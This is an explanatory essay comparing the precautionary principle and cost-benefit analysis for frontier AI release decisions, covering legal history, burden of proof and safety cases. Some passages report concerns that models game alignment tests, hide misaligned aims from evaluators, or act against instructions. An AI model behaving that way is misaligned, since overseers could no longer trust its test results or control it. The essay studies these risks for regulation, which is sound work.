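# The precautionary burden of proof and cost-benefit analysis in decisions about frontier AI

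## The decision and the two ways of making it

The precautionary principle and cost-benefit analysis are two established rules for deciding whether to allow an activity that may turn out to be dangerous. Governments developed both while regulating pollution and industry, mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s. People now apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. (The newest flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier AI in late 2026. A program that only reads chest X-rays is not, however well it reads them.)

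A developer wants to train a model, or to release one it has already trained, and nobody yet knows everything the model can do. The decision depends on whether the developer must show that the model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous, how good the evidence has to be, and whether the developer may proceed if neither side can show anything conclusive.

People with influence over policy disagree about the answer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wants product liability to discipline developers instead of an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability lets a developer release a model and makes it pay for any damage afterwards, whereas an approval regime prevents release until someone approves the model. Lorica (2026), a self-described sceptic of new regulation, wrote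 in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that it was practical in principle to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. He then asked who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

The question also arises before a model is released. In the summer of 2026, badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models involved were not yet public. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for those experiments.

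### The terms

The vocabulary is easier to learn from a more ordinary example than AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, uses the example of a company that wants to build a plant near an environmentally fragile area, such as a wetland.

The *burden of proof* determines who must produce the evidence, and so who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company wants to build a plant and the studies of it are inconclusive. The company can build if the regulator carries the burden, but not if the company carries it. Ethics Unwrapped calls moving the burden from the regulator to the company the most controversial part of the precautionary principle.

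The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. A regulator might ask the company to show that a spill is unlikely, or that it is all but impossible, and a company could meet the first standard but not the second. Courts also set standards of proof. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, equates the American criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", with a probability above 99% but short of certainty.

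A *trigger* is the minimum evidence of danger needed for a precautionary rule to apply. It usually requires both a threat of serious damage and some minimum level of scientific knowledge to support it. A laboratory finding that the plant's solvent kills fish might be enough, but a neighbour's hunch would not.

The *default* is what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. Either building work starts or the site stays empty. The default normally goes against whoever bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't have to. For example, a regulator could let an existing plant keep running while the company gathers the evidence it must provide.

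Any such rule can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* (statisticians call it a type I error) restricts something that would have done no serious harm, such as a plant that would never have leaked. A *miss* (a type II error) allows something that does serious harm, such as a plant that poisons the wetland. Kaivanto describes them as a mistaken red light and a mistaken green light. A miss is easier to notice, because people can see a poisoned wetland but not a harmless plant that nobody built.

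*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the plant has a 90% chance of running cleanly and bringing in $10 million, and a 10% chance of a spill that causes a net loss of $40 million. The expected value of building it is 0.9 × $10 million minus 0.1 × $40 million, or $5 million.

### Precaution and its West German origins

Under the precautionary approach, if an activity may do serious harm, scientific uncertainty about that harm is no reason to put off preventing it. The approach is a family of rules, and Kaivanto puts the number of definitions in circulation at over twenty. The weak version, which appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, calls for cost-effective measures and does not assign the burden of proof. A regulator following it may not use doubt as an excuse for doing nothing, but still has to work out what to do. The strong version,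 from the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity, so any remaining doubt counts against the proponent.

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*; *Vorsorge* is roughly the care one takes in advance. The idea is much older than the term. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds it in an early thirteenth-century book of Jewish aphorisms, where the skilled physician is the one who can prevent sickness. He traces the principle's legal origins to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s and dates its first appearance in English-language documents to 1982. Jordan and O'Riordan, in *The Precautionary Principle in Contemporary Environmental Policy and Politics*, also trace the principle to West German environmental policy. Kaivanto says it emerged there in the 1970s as part of the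 response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea, but notes that some authors date it to the late 1960s and include Sweden and Switzerland.

Acid rain helps to explain the appeal. Sulphur from a great many chimneys comes down as acid a long way off, and tying the damage in one forest to any particular chimney takes years of research, during which all the chimneys go on smoking. A government that waits for proof of cause has in effect decided to permit the damage in the meantime. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, still explains the principle along these lines: one acts early even when knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or cause of the damage is incomplete. (The agency's account has a second half, about conserving water, soil and air for the long term, which has no obvious counterpart for AI models.)

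### Cost-benefit analysis and American regulatory review

Cost-benefit analysis compares the available options, which for an AI model might be to release it, release it with restrictions, wait, or refuse release. The analyst estimates the possible outcomes of each option, assigns each outcome a probability and usually a monetary value, and recommends the option whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs by the most. The analyst expresses doubt as a probability. For example, an analyst who is unsure whether a plant will leak might assign a leak a 10% probability and continue the calculation, whereas a strong precautionary rule would halt the plant until the company resolved the doubt.

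The White House brought cost-benefit analysis into American government over about a decade. President Nixon's Quality of Life Review required an analysis of the benefits and costs of regulations, and focused mostly on the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Tozzi (2023), in *OIRA*, it was the first programme to put agencies' rules under White House oversight. The next version was a response to the inflation of the mid-1970s. The Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that the early regulatory analyses were called "inflation impact statements" because many observers wondered whether the growth of regulation was pushing prices up.

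President Reagan's Executive Order 12291, of 17 February 1981, was the first to require both cost-benefit analysis and central review of rules across the whole government. For major rules, including any with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more, an agency had to send its analysis to the president's budget office before proposing the rule, as Harrington, Heinzerling and Morgenstern describe in *Controversies Surrounding Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The order's own effect is debatable. Rudalevige (2018), in *Beyond Structure and Process*, gives more of the credit for the reviewers' effectiveness to the preceding ten years of presidential experiments. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with one that kept its essentials, and Clinton's order has stayed in place under later presidents of both parties.

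The 1981 order directed agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. This put the burden of proof on the regulator. An agency with inconclusive numbers would have difficulty justifying a rule unless a statute required it. The Center for Progressive Reform counts ninety-five rules that agencies withdrew or the budget office sent back in 1981, and eighty-seven in 1982. These were not all defeats, because a rule sent back for reconsideration could return in another form. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Reagan Orders Cost-Benefit Analysis of Regulations* (1981) placed the order within a campaign to relieve the private sector of the burden of complying with federal rules.

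Cost-benefit analysis doesn't require that arrangement. A government could instead make the company show that the benefits of its plant exceed the costs, and forbid the plant if the company fails. So people who object that cost-benefit analysis favours industry may be objecting to the calculation itself or to the default that American practice attached to it.

### Each approach can permit or forbid

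Cost-benefit analysis can also be a careful approach, because large harms weigh heavily in an expected value even when they are improbable. In the plant example, the expected value was plus $5 million when a spill would cost $40 million. If the spill would cost $400 million instead, the expected value drops to minus $31 million and the analysis comes out against building, although a spill is no more likely than before.

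Precaution, for its part, can let things through. If the evidence of danger falls short of the trigger, the rule never comes into play. The weak version leaves out measures that are not cost-effective, and the strong version allows the plant once the company has met the standard of proof. (A standard of complete certainty is another matter, because no company could meet it.)

Kaivanto goes further and argues that the weak version is itself a kind of cost accounting. In his model, the regulator compares the expected cost of a false alarm with the expected cost of a miss. The regulator should forbid when a miss would be far costlier, permit when a false alarm would be far costlier, and wait and monitor in between. He does not extend this to the stronger versions, which in his view treat some values as ones nobody may trade for money.

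The disagreement is over how to treat inconclusive evidence. Cost-benefit analysis converts it into a probability and bases the decision on the sum of expected costs and benefits, while strong precaution requires deciding against whoever wants to go ahead.

### The evidence in late 2026

Evidence about frontier AI is normally inconclusive. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. On its original chart, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, and the new results show some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated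 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models remain weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. This matters for safety because designing a test for a danger that nobody has yet seen also requires judgement, so human testers cannot yet hand that work to the models whose progress they are trying to keep up with.

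The pace of AI progress may be increasing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Even people who had seen the redacted material could interpret much of it in more than one way.

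Thresholds are no easier to apply. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. They could not be certain, even with extensive access to non-public data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had a narrower basis. It relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though it redacted nothing.

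Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its makers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. She finds the companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If she is right, both approaches are in difficulty, because nobody knows how to prove safety, as a precautionary rule requires of the developer, or how to estimate with confidence the probability that a cost-benefit analysis needs.

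Legislators have so far asked for less than either a precautionary burden of proof or a cost-benefit analysis would require. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The release case

An invented case lets us compare the two approaches on the same facts. A developer has finished training a frontier model and wants to release it. Release would yield $50 billion of benefit over one year, $25 billion in each half. It also carries an estimated 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The developer has run the available tests, and they cannot rule that harm out. These figures describe no actual model and are used mainly because they are easy to work with.

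The 1% should still be treated with some suspicion. It is a judgement, because too few such models have been released to measure how often disaster follows, and a reasonable person might defend a figure several times higher or lower. The case also leaves open who must show what. One regulator might expect the developer to prove the model safe, while another expects to weigh the benefit against the harm. Both have the same evidence, and each has to decide whether to allow the model's release today, in six months, or not at all.

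## What the Rio Declaration and stronger versions require

Some versions of the precautionary principle would require the regulator in the release case to refuse the model, while others would allow a release with safeguards. The versions sometimes differ by only a phrase, so their exact wording matters. They were written with pollution, wildlife and cloning in mind rather than AI, and applying them to a model is an analogy unless a court or legislature adopts it.

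### Principle 15, clause by clause

The most widely quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

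The phrase about capabilities scales the duty to what a state can afford and administer. Principle 11 similarly states that environmental standards suited to some countries may impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others, especially developing ones. By analogy, a government with no staff able to test a frontier model would owe less than one with a large testing institute. Either way, the duty falls on governments, and the sentence does not mention developers.

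The Declaration's precautionary principle applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so serious damage counts even if it can be repaired later. But the Declaration doesn't define how much evidence is needed to establish a "threat". In the release case, $2 trillion of harm is clearly serious, so the dispute would be over whether a 1% probability based on judgement is enough. A government that wanted to do nothing would probably argue that it isn't.

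The clause about scientific certainty prevents a government from declining to act simply because scientists still disagree. The government may still decline because the damage would be slight, the available measures cost too much, or it lacks the means. Kaivanto points out that the clause covers more than complete ignorance. Analysts who have a probability estimate with a wide spread around it, such as the disputed 1%, still lack full certainty.

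The remaining term, "cost-effective", was added late. A 1990 ministerial declaration from a United Nations conference for Europe, quoted in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), has nearly the same sentence as Rio but without the term. The *Precautionary Principle* (2001), a policy statement from the Sierra Club, the American environmental group, repeats Rio's sentence almost word for word but drops "cost-effective". People on both sides evidently thought the term affected what the sentence required.

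No clause of the Rio Declaration assigns the burden of proof. Principle 17 comes closest by requiring an environmental impact assessment before a national authority decides on an activity likely to do significant damage. Somebody must therefore produce evidence, but the Declaration does not settle who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Sunstein, a legal scholar who thinks the strong versions forbid every option, including inaction, describes the weakest versions as ones "to which no reasonable person could object". Principle 15 is so weak that it gives the regulator in the release case little help in deciding whether to refuse the model, restrict it or watch it closely.

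### Cheapest means or worthwhile ends

A cost-effectiveness test identifies the cheapest way to reach a given goal. A cost-benefit test also compares the cost with the value of reaching the goal, so a measure can be cost-effective without being worth its cost.

In the earlier example, the plant near the wetland has a 10% chance of a spill, with a gain of $10 million if there is no spill and a net loss of $40 million if there is one. Suppose the regulator wants to cut that chance to 1%, and the company could do it with a stronger tank for $3 million or by moving the plant for $6 million. The tank is the cost-effective choice. It also passes a cost-benefit test, because the cut raises the plant's expected value by $4.5 million. If no such tank existed, moving the plant would be the cheapest way to reach the goal, but it would fail the cost-benefit test because $6 million is more than $4.5 million.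 A regulator who reads "cost-effective" as "cheapest means" could require the move anyway.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) take this narrower reading in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They cite the 1992 climate convention, which describes cost-effective measures as those that secure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost", meaning by the cheapest means.

Kaivanto instead takes "cost-effective" to mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. He grants that the term could refer to cost-effectiveness analysis, but he objects to that method's assumptions that people are willing to pay the same for each further unit of safety, however much they already have, and that everyone is willing to pay the same amount.

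This is a reasonable objection to a method in economics, but it is weaker as evidence of what the governments at Rio agreed to, and the climate convention's wording counts against it. Still, Kaivanto's reading addresses a gap in the cheapest-means test, which doesn't determine how much safety a regulator should pay for. A government that applied only that test could spend any sum on any goal, as long as it chose the cheapest way to reach it.

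In the release case, under the cheapest-means reading, the regulator could not refuse to allow the model's release if restricting access gave the same protection at lower cost. On Kaivanto's reading, the regulator would also have to drop the restrictions if they cost more than the harm they prevented.

### Versions that move the burden

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is older and stricter than the Rio Declaration. Paragraph 11 requires an "exhaustive examination" before any activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature, and the activity's proponents must demonstrate "that expected benefits outweigh potential damage to nature". Where the potential adverse effects are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". The Assembly adopted the Charter by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions; the United States cast the only vote against.

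The Charter therefore combines a test of benefits against damage with a requirement that the proponent prove the test is met, though people often treat these as opposing approaches. The comparison is lopsided because it sets *expected* benefits against *potential* damage, which a strict reader could take to mean all possible damage, however improbable.

The commentary *Stockholm Declaration* (2014) says that planners of the Rio conference had hoped for an "Earth Charter" modeled on the 1982 text, and it describes the resulting declaration as a compromise. This history helps explain why the Rio Declaration does not assign the burden of proof, even though the text governments had endorsed ten years earlier did.

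Campaigners and academics put the burden of proof back into the principle. In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives their statement. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It also says that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

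Unlike the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement does not mention costs or national capabilities, and the harm need not be serious or irreversible, as Kaivanto observes. He also finds the word "should" ambiguous. It might express a moral imperative that holds regardless of cost, or something desirable that a government weighs against its other obligations, and he thinks the participants meant the former. The statement doesn't set a standard of proof either, though the organisers come close to setting one in their summary, which would make those responsible for an activity "vouch for its harmlessness". They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. But the statement also requires an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action, so it is less of an automatic veto than its reputation suggests.

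The most demanding version comes from *Cloning* (Blackwelder, 2002), testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, was speaking about human cloning and genetic modification. His version applies when an activity risks significant damage to health or the environment and scientists are uncertain about the nature or likelihood of that damage. Decisions should then prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this the super-strong version. Read literally, it requires certainty. According to Kaivanto, continental European civil courts require less, with a standard of proof that scholars have put at 90%, 95% or 99.8%.

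| Version | Trigger | Burden of proof | Standard of proof | Role of cost | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature | Proponent | Benefits outweigh potential damage, and people fully understand the effects | Benefits count in the proponent's favour | Activity should not proceed |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Unassigned | None given | Measures must be cost-effective | None given, but doubt alone cannot justify delay |
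| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Threat of harm to health or the environment | Proponent | None given (harmlessness, in the organisers' summary) | Absent | Precautionary measures of an unspecified kind |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | Risk of significant damage, with scientific uncertainty about it | Whoever wants to proceed | Evidence that the damage will not occur | Absent | No activity |

By analogy, each of them gives a different result in the release case. Under Rio, the regulator would look for cost-effective protection now, and a staged release might be enough. Under the World Charter, the developer would have to show that its $50 billion of benefit outweighs the potential damage, which it cannot do if potential damage means the full $2 trillion. Even if the developer could show this, the release would still fail the Charter's requirements because the developer's tests have left the model's effects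 poorly understood.

Under Wingspread, the outcome depends on a standard of proof that the regulator would have to invent. A regulator who required proof of harmlessness would refuse the model, while one who required only that it be "probably safe" might accept a 99% chance of no disaster. Blackwelder's version gives the clearest answer. It forbids release today, and would still forbid it in six months unless the developer could prove by then that the harm will not happen. It is hard to see what test could prove that about a general-purpose system.

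### What courts and officials have made of it

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to read a reversed burden of proof into a precautionary text that lacked one. Uruguay had authorised a large pulp mill on the river that the two countries share, and a 1975 treaty governed the river's use. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to establish that the mill would not cause significant damage. As a fallback, it argued that the treaty put an equal burden on both countries.

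The court rejected both arguments. It held that a party that asserts a fact must establish it. A precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but it did not shift that burden to Uruguay. The court added that the other side should still co-operate by providing the evidence it has.

Because Argentina bore the burden of proof, it lost on biodiversity and air pollution, where the court found the evidence insufficient. Uruguay maintained that its own evidence was strong enough to win even with the burden reversed. The court did find that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. But it also held that once the negotiation period had ended, Uruguay could go on building at its own risk while the case was pending.

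Judge Cançado Trindade was unhappy with how little the court said about the principle itself. He wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* that both countries had invoked it and that the court had missed "a unique occasion" to contribute to environmental law.

*Pulp Mills* concerned what one state must prove against another in court, under a treaty with no express clause on the burden of proof. It does not prevent a legislature from making developers prove safety to a regulator, and governments have written clauses that shift the burden this way. Druzin and colleagues cite a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, which required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not endanger human health or marine life. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation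 of the Burden of Proof*, treats a shifted burden as one of several interpretations of the principle.

The judicial argument for reversing the burden of proof dates from 1995, when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to resume its old case against French nuclear tests. Judge Weeramantry, dissenting, reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage should carry the burden because it may hold most of the information about that damage. Druzin and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI developers. It fits in that outsiders depend on companies such as Anthropic for access to internal evidence, but a developer can hold all the data about its model and still not understand the model. Forcing disclosure, as the court's remark about co-operation in *Pulp Mills* suggests, would address outsiders' lack of access without moving the burden, but not the developer's lack of understanding.

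European Union courts have gone further than the International Court of Justice, though they apply EU law and bind only those subject to it. In Artegodan v Commission, the EU's General Court acknowledged that the treaty mentioned the precautionary principle only in connection with environmental policy, but held that the principle also covers health and consumer safety. It held that authorities must take appropriate measures against potential risks and put the environment, health and consumer safety ahead of economic interests.

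The Court of Justice used more permissive language in 2010, in a case between the company Gowan and Italy's health ministry. When studies are too few, inconclusive or imprecise to establish whether a risk exists or how large it is, but real harm to public health is likely if the risk materialises, the principle "justifies the adoption of restrictive measures", provided they are objective and non-discriminatory. So a regulator needs some account of how the harm would occur and how bad it would be, but need not establish its probability. Under *Gowan*, a European regulator may restrict a product, while under *Artegodan* it must act, though that judgment leaves open what counts as appropriate action.

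The European Commission published its Communication on the Precautionary Principle in February 2000. The Communication calls for measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection and adds that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". Officials are to weigh costs and benefits but not base the decision on them alone. Precautionary measures are also provisional under the Communication and subject to review when new scientific results arrive. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health similarly let members adopt measures provisionally where the scientific evidence is insufficient.

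Under this guidance, an EU-style regulator could hold the model back for six months and then review the decision. The delay only makes sense if someone uses it to produce evidence. Otherwise, the regulator would have no new reason to lift the ban at the review, and the ban would in effect be permanent.

### Does the principle oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues think that governments already have a legal duty to act against the risk that AI causes human extinction. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and AI, more than a third thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Other experts dismiss the idea. Because experts disagree, Druzin and colleagues argue, this is the kind of unsettled scientific question the precautionary principle is meant for, and the level of alarm is enough to count as a threat of serious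 or irreversible damage. They hold that the principle has become a general principle of international law, applies beyond the environment, and requires action where the danger is grave. They consider existing rules inadequate, including the EU's AI Act, which does not directly address extinction.

One objection to applying Principle 15 to AI is that it concerns the environment. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that, in general international law, the precautionary principle applied only to the environment. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". In response, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the *Artegodan* judgment, and Rio's Principle 1, which places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

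The appeal to Rio's opening principle is weak. That principle states whom environmental protection is for, and a cyberattack by an AI model is not environmental damage just because it hurts people. The treaties are better evidence because they show that governments have accepted precaution about threats to health. But each treaty covers only its own subject, and none covers AI.

A second reply is that the principle permits action without requiring it. The international lawyer James Crawford says it implies that precautionary regulation "is justified" when the evidence is unclear, and *Gowan* uses the same verb. On this reading, a state that restricts a model can cite the principle if a trading partner complains, but it would not be acting unlawfully if it left the model alone.

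Druzin and colleagues respond that Rio uses "shall". It does, but only to bar governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, and a government may still hold back over cost or foreign competition. The Declaration is also not a binding treaty. They have a better argument from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In 2011 its seabed chamber linked precaution to due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care, and applied that duty wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal held that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Those opinions show that precaution can be a duty, but both concern the sea. Trouwborst himself thinks that states must act on reasonable grounds for concern, so one can accept the duty and still deny that it extends to AI.

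The more promising argument in their article is based on human rights. States must protect the right to life against private companies as well as their own officials, and the UN Human Rights Committee extends this duty to "reasonably foreseeable" threats that may never materialise. The committee has expressly endorsed precaution, but in a passage about environmental degradation and climate change. In a 2022 case against Australia, it considered dangers from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away but did not find a violation of the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required more. In a 1997 case over a Swiss power station's licence, the complainants failed because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger.

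A court that followed the broader decisions could well find that a state must assess the dangers of frontier AI and supervise the companies building it. This duty is narrower than a duty to prevent extinction, but a court could recognise it without deciding whether extinction is likely. A legal rule that developers must prove safety before release would require new law. Druzin and colleagues favour such a rule but concede that the reversed burden of proof "has not yet received sufficient international support".

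A duty to regulate would not decide the release case either. The European court's description of the duty covers licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, but it leaves states a good deal of choice about how to fulfil it, and Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form AI regulation should take. A government could appoint inspectors, make the developer disclose its tests, allow the release, and argue with some plausibility that it had met its obligation.

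## Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A legislature that wanted more than inspections and disclosure could forbid the release until the developer had shown that the model was safe. The developer in the release case would then lose, because its tests are inconclusive. But naming who bears the burden leaves most of the decision open. Lawmakers also have to settle what triggers the burden, what the developer must prove and to what standard, who judges the evidence, and what happens by default.

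### Why the developer

The arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers concern what developers know and what they stand to gain. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and access to information. It concludes that governments should begin with broad safety principles and close oversight. This proposal is milder than reversing the burden of proof, but the usual case for reversing it relies on the same assumptions.

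Judge Weeramantry's point about information applies here, since a regulator that bore the burden of proof would have to build its case on evidence from the developer. The developer can also run experiments that outsiders cannot, and making release depend on the results gives it a reason to run them.

In the release case, suppose the developer would earn $5 billion of the $50 billion benefit and could pay at most $200 billion in damages before going bankrupt. Other people would bear nine-tenths of the $2 trillion disaster. At a 1% chance of disaster, the developer's expected gain is about $3 billion, and it would still be positive at 2%. Liability alone cannot correct this incentive, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

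The same incentive is a reason to distrust a developer's evidence. A company that wants to release its model may well stop testing once the results look good. Moving the burden of proof to the developer therefore does little unless someone else judges the evidence.

### From trigger to default

A law could apply the duty to every model above a certain size, or only to models that have shown a dangerous ability in tests. The policy Anthropic applied to its own models in May 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Because doubt alone can trigger a rule like this, the disputed 1% in the release case would be enough. It would not be enough under a rule that required tests to have shown a dangerous ability.

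The law must also state what the developer has to prove, since "the model is safe" is too vague to test. The developer might have to show that the model lacks a particular ability, that it adds little to what people can do without it, or that the chance of a disaster of a given size is below a given level. A useful claim also specifies the conditions of use, because a developer that could not show its model to be safe for anyone to download might be able to show that it is safe for a few hundred vetted customers who use it on the developer's servers.

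The standard of proof is different from the level of risk in the claim, though the two are easy to confuse. If a developer must show with 95% confidence that the chance of disaster is below 0.1%, the standard of proof is 95% and the level of risk is 0.1%. Lawmakers can make the rule stricter by raising the first number or lowering the second.

The judge could be the developer, an outside evaluator or a government agency. Schuett and colleagues think that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them, which suggests that the developer should make the case and an agency should rule on it. Outside evaluators have relevant skills but no power. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that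 some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The lack of authority seems the most serious problem, because more money would let METR hire more people but would not let it stop a release.

Finally, the default might be to hold the model back, to release it with restrictions, or to allow it during the review. Two laws can both put the burden on the developer and still differ greatly. A lenient law might require the developer to show that the chance of disaster is more likely than not below 2%, and let it release the model with safeguards during the review. A strict law might require it to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1%, and hold the model back until then. In the release case, the developer's 1% estimate would probably satisfy the lenient law but could not satisfy the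 strict one, so the standard of proof and the claim to be proved matter as much as who bears the burden.

### Proving a negative

A common objection is that a reversed burden of proof amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove a negative. This is true of Blackwelder's version, which no test of a general-purpose model could satisfy. But the objection does not apply if the developer must instead support a claim such as "the chance of a disaster is below 0.1% a year", because evidence can raise or lower confidence in a number. The nuclear and aviation industries already argue for the safety of their systems in roughly this way.

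Still, a claim about a number can be unprovable for now. Cotra finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months. If no developer has a method for showing that the chance is below 0.1%, a law requiring developers to show this would ban release until someone invents a method. Some lawmakers may want such a ban, and they should say so. Officials who do not want one may be tempted to accept a weak proof, such as a document of several thousand pages that only a company with a large compliance department could write and hardly anyone at the agency could check.

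### Building a safety case

The nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how one would work for a frontier model. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a regulator or the company's board, then uses it to approve or refuse. The system is presumed unsafe unless the argument is convincing, so a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer.

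In the release case, the developer's *claim* might be that a six-month release on its own servers, with monitoring, carries less than a 0.1% chance of disaster. The *argument* covers three routes to disaster: a cyberattack, a biological weapon, and the model acting against its instructions. For each route, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough, that the safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The *evidence* would include test results, reports from outsiders hired to attack the safeguards, and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release. An *independent reviewer* looks for a route that the developer left out, a test that does not support the step that relies on it, or an assumption that will soon be false.

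Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that, for illustration, treats the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year. The case relies on inability, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. It also allows for a year of improvement in the tools around the model, and requires a new safety case once progress has used up that allowance. This expiry condition matters because a model that could not carry out an attack in January may be able to by June, once someone has connected it to better software.

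Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when people began to doubt that following design rules was enough. Critics say safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

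Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's tests of the current ones. The other two, which concern how training can go wrong, are only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

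Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail together. If a model could hide its aims from the current tests, its predecessors might have hidden theirs too, and then the two better subclaims would fail for the same reason. A reviewer should spend time on dependencies like this, because anyone who checks each subclaim separately will miss them.

### Three thousand clean trials

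The evidence in a safety case usually includes a count of failures in testing. Suppose the developer runs *n* independent trials of talking the model into helping with an attack and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

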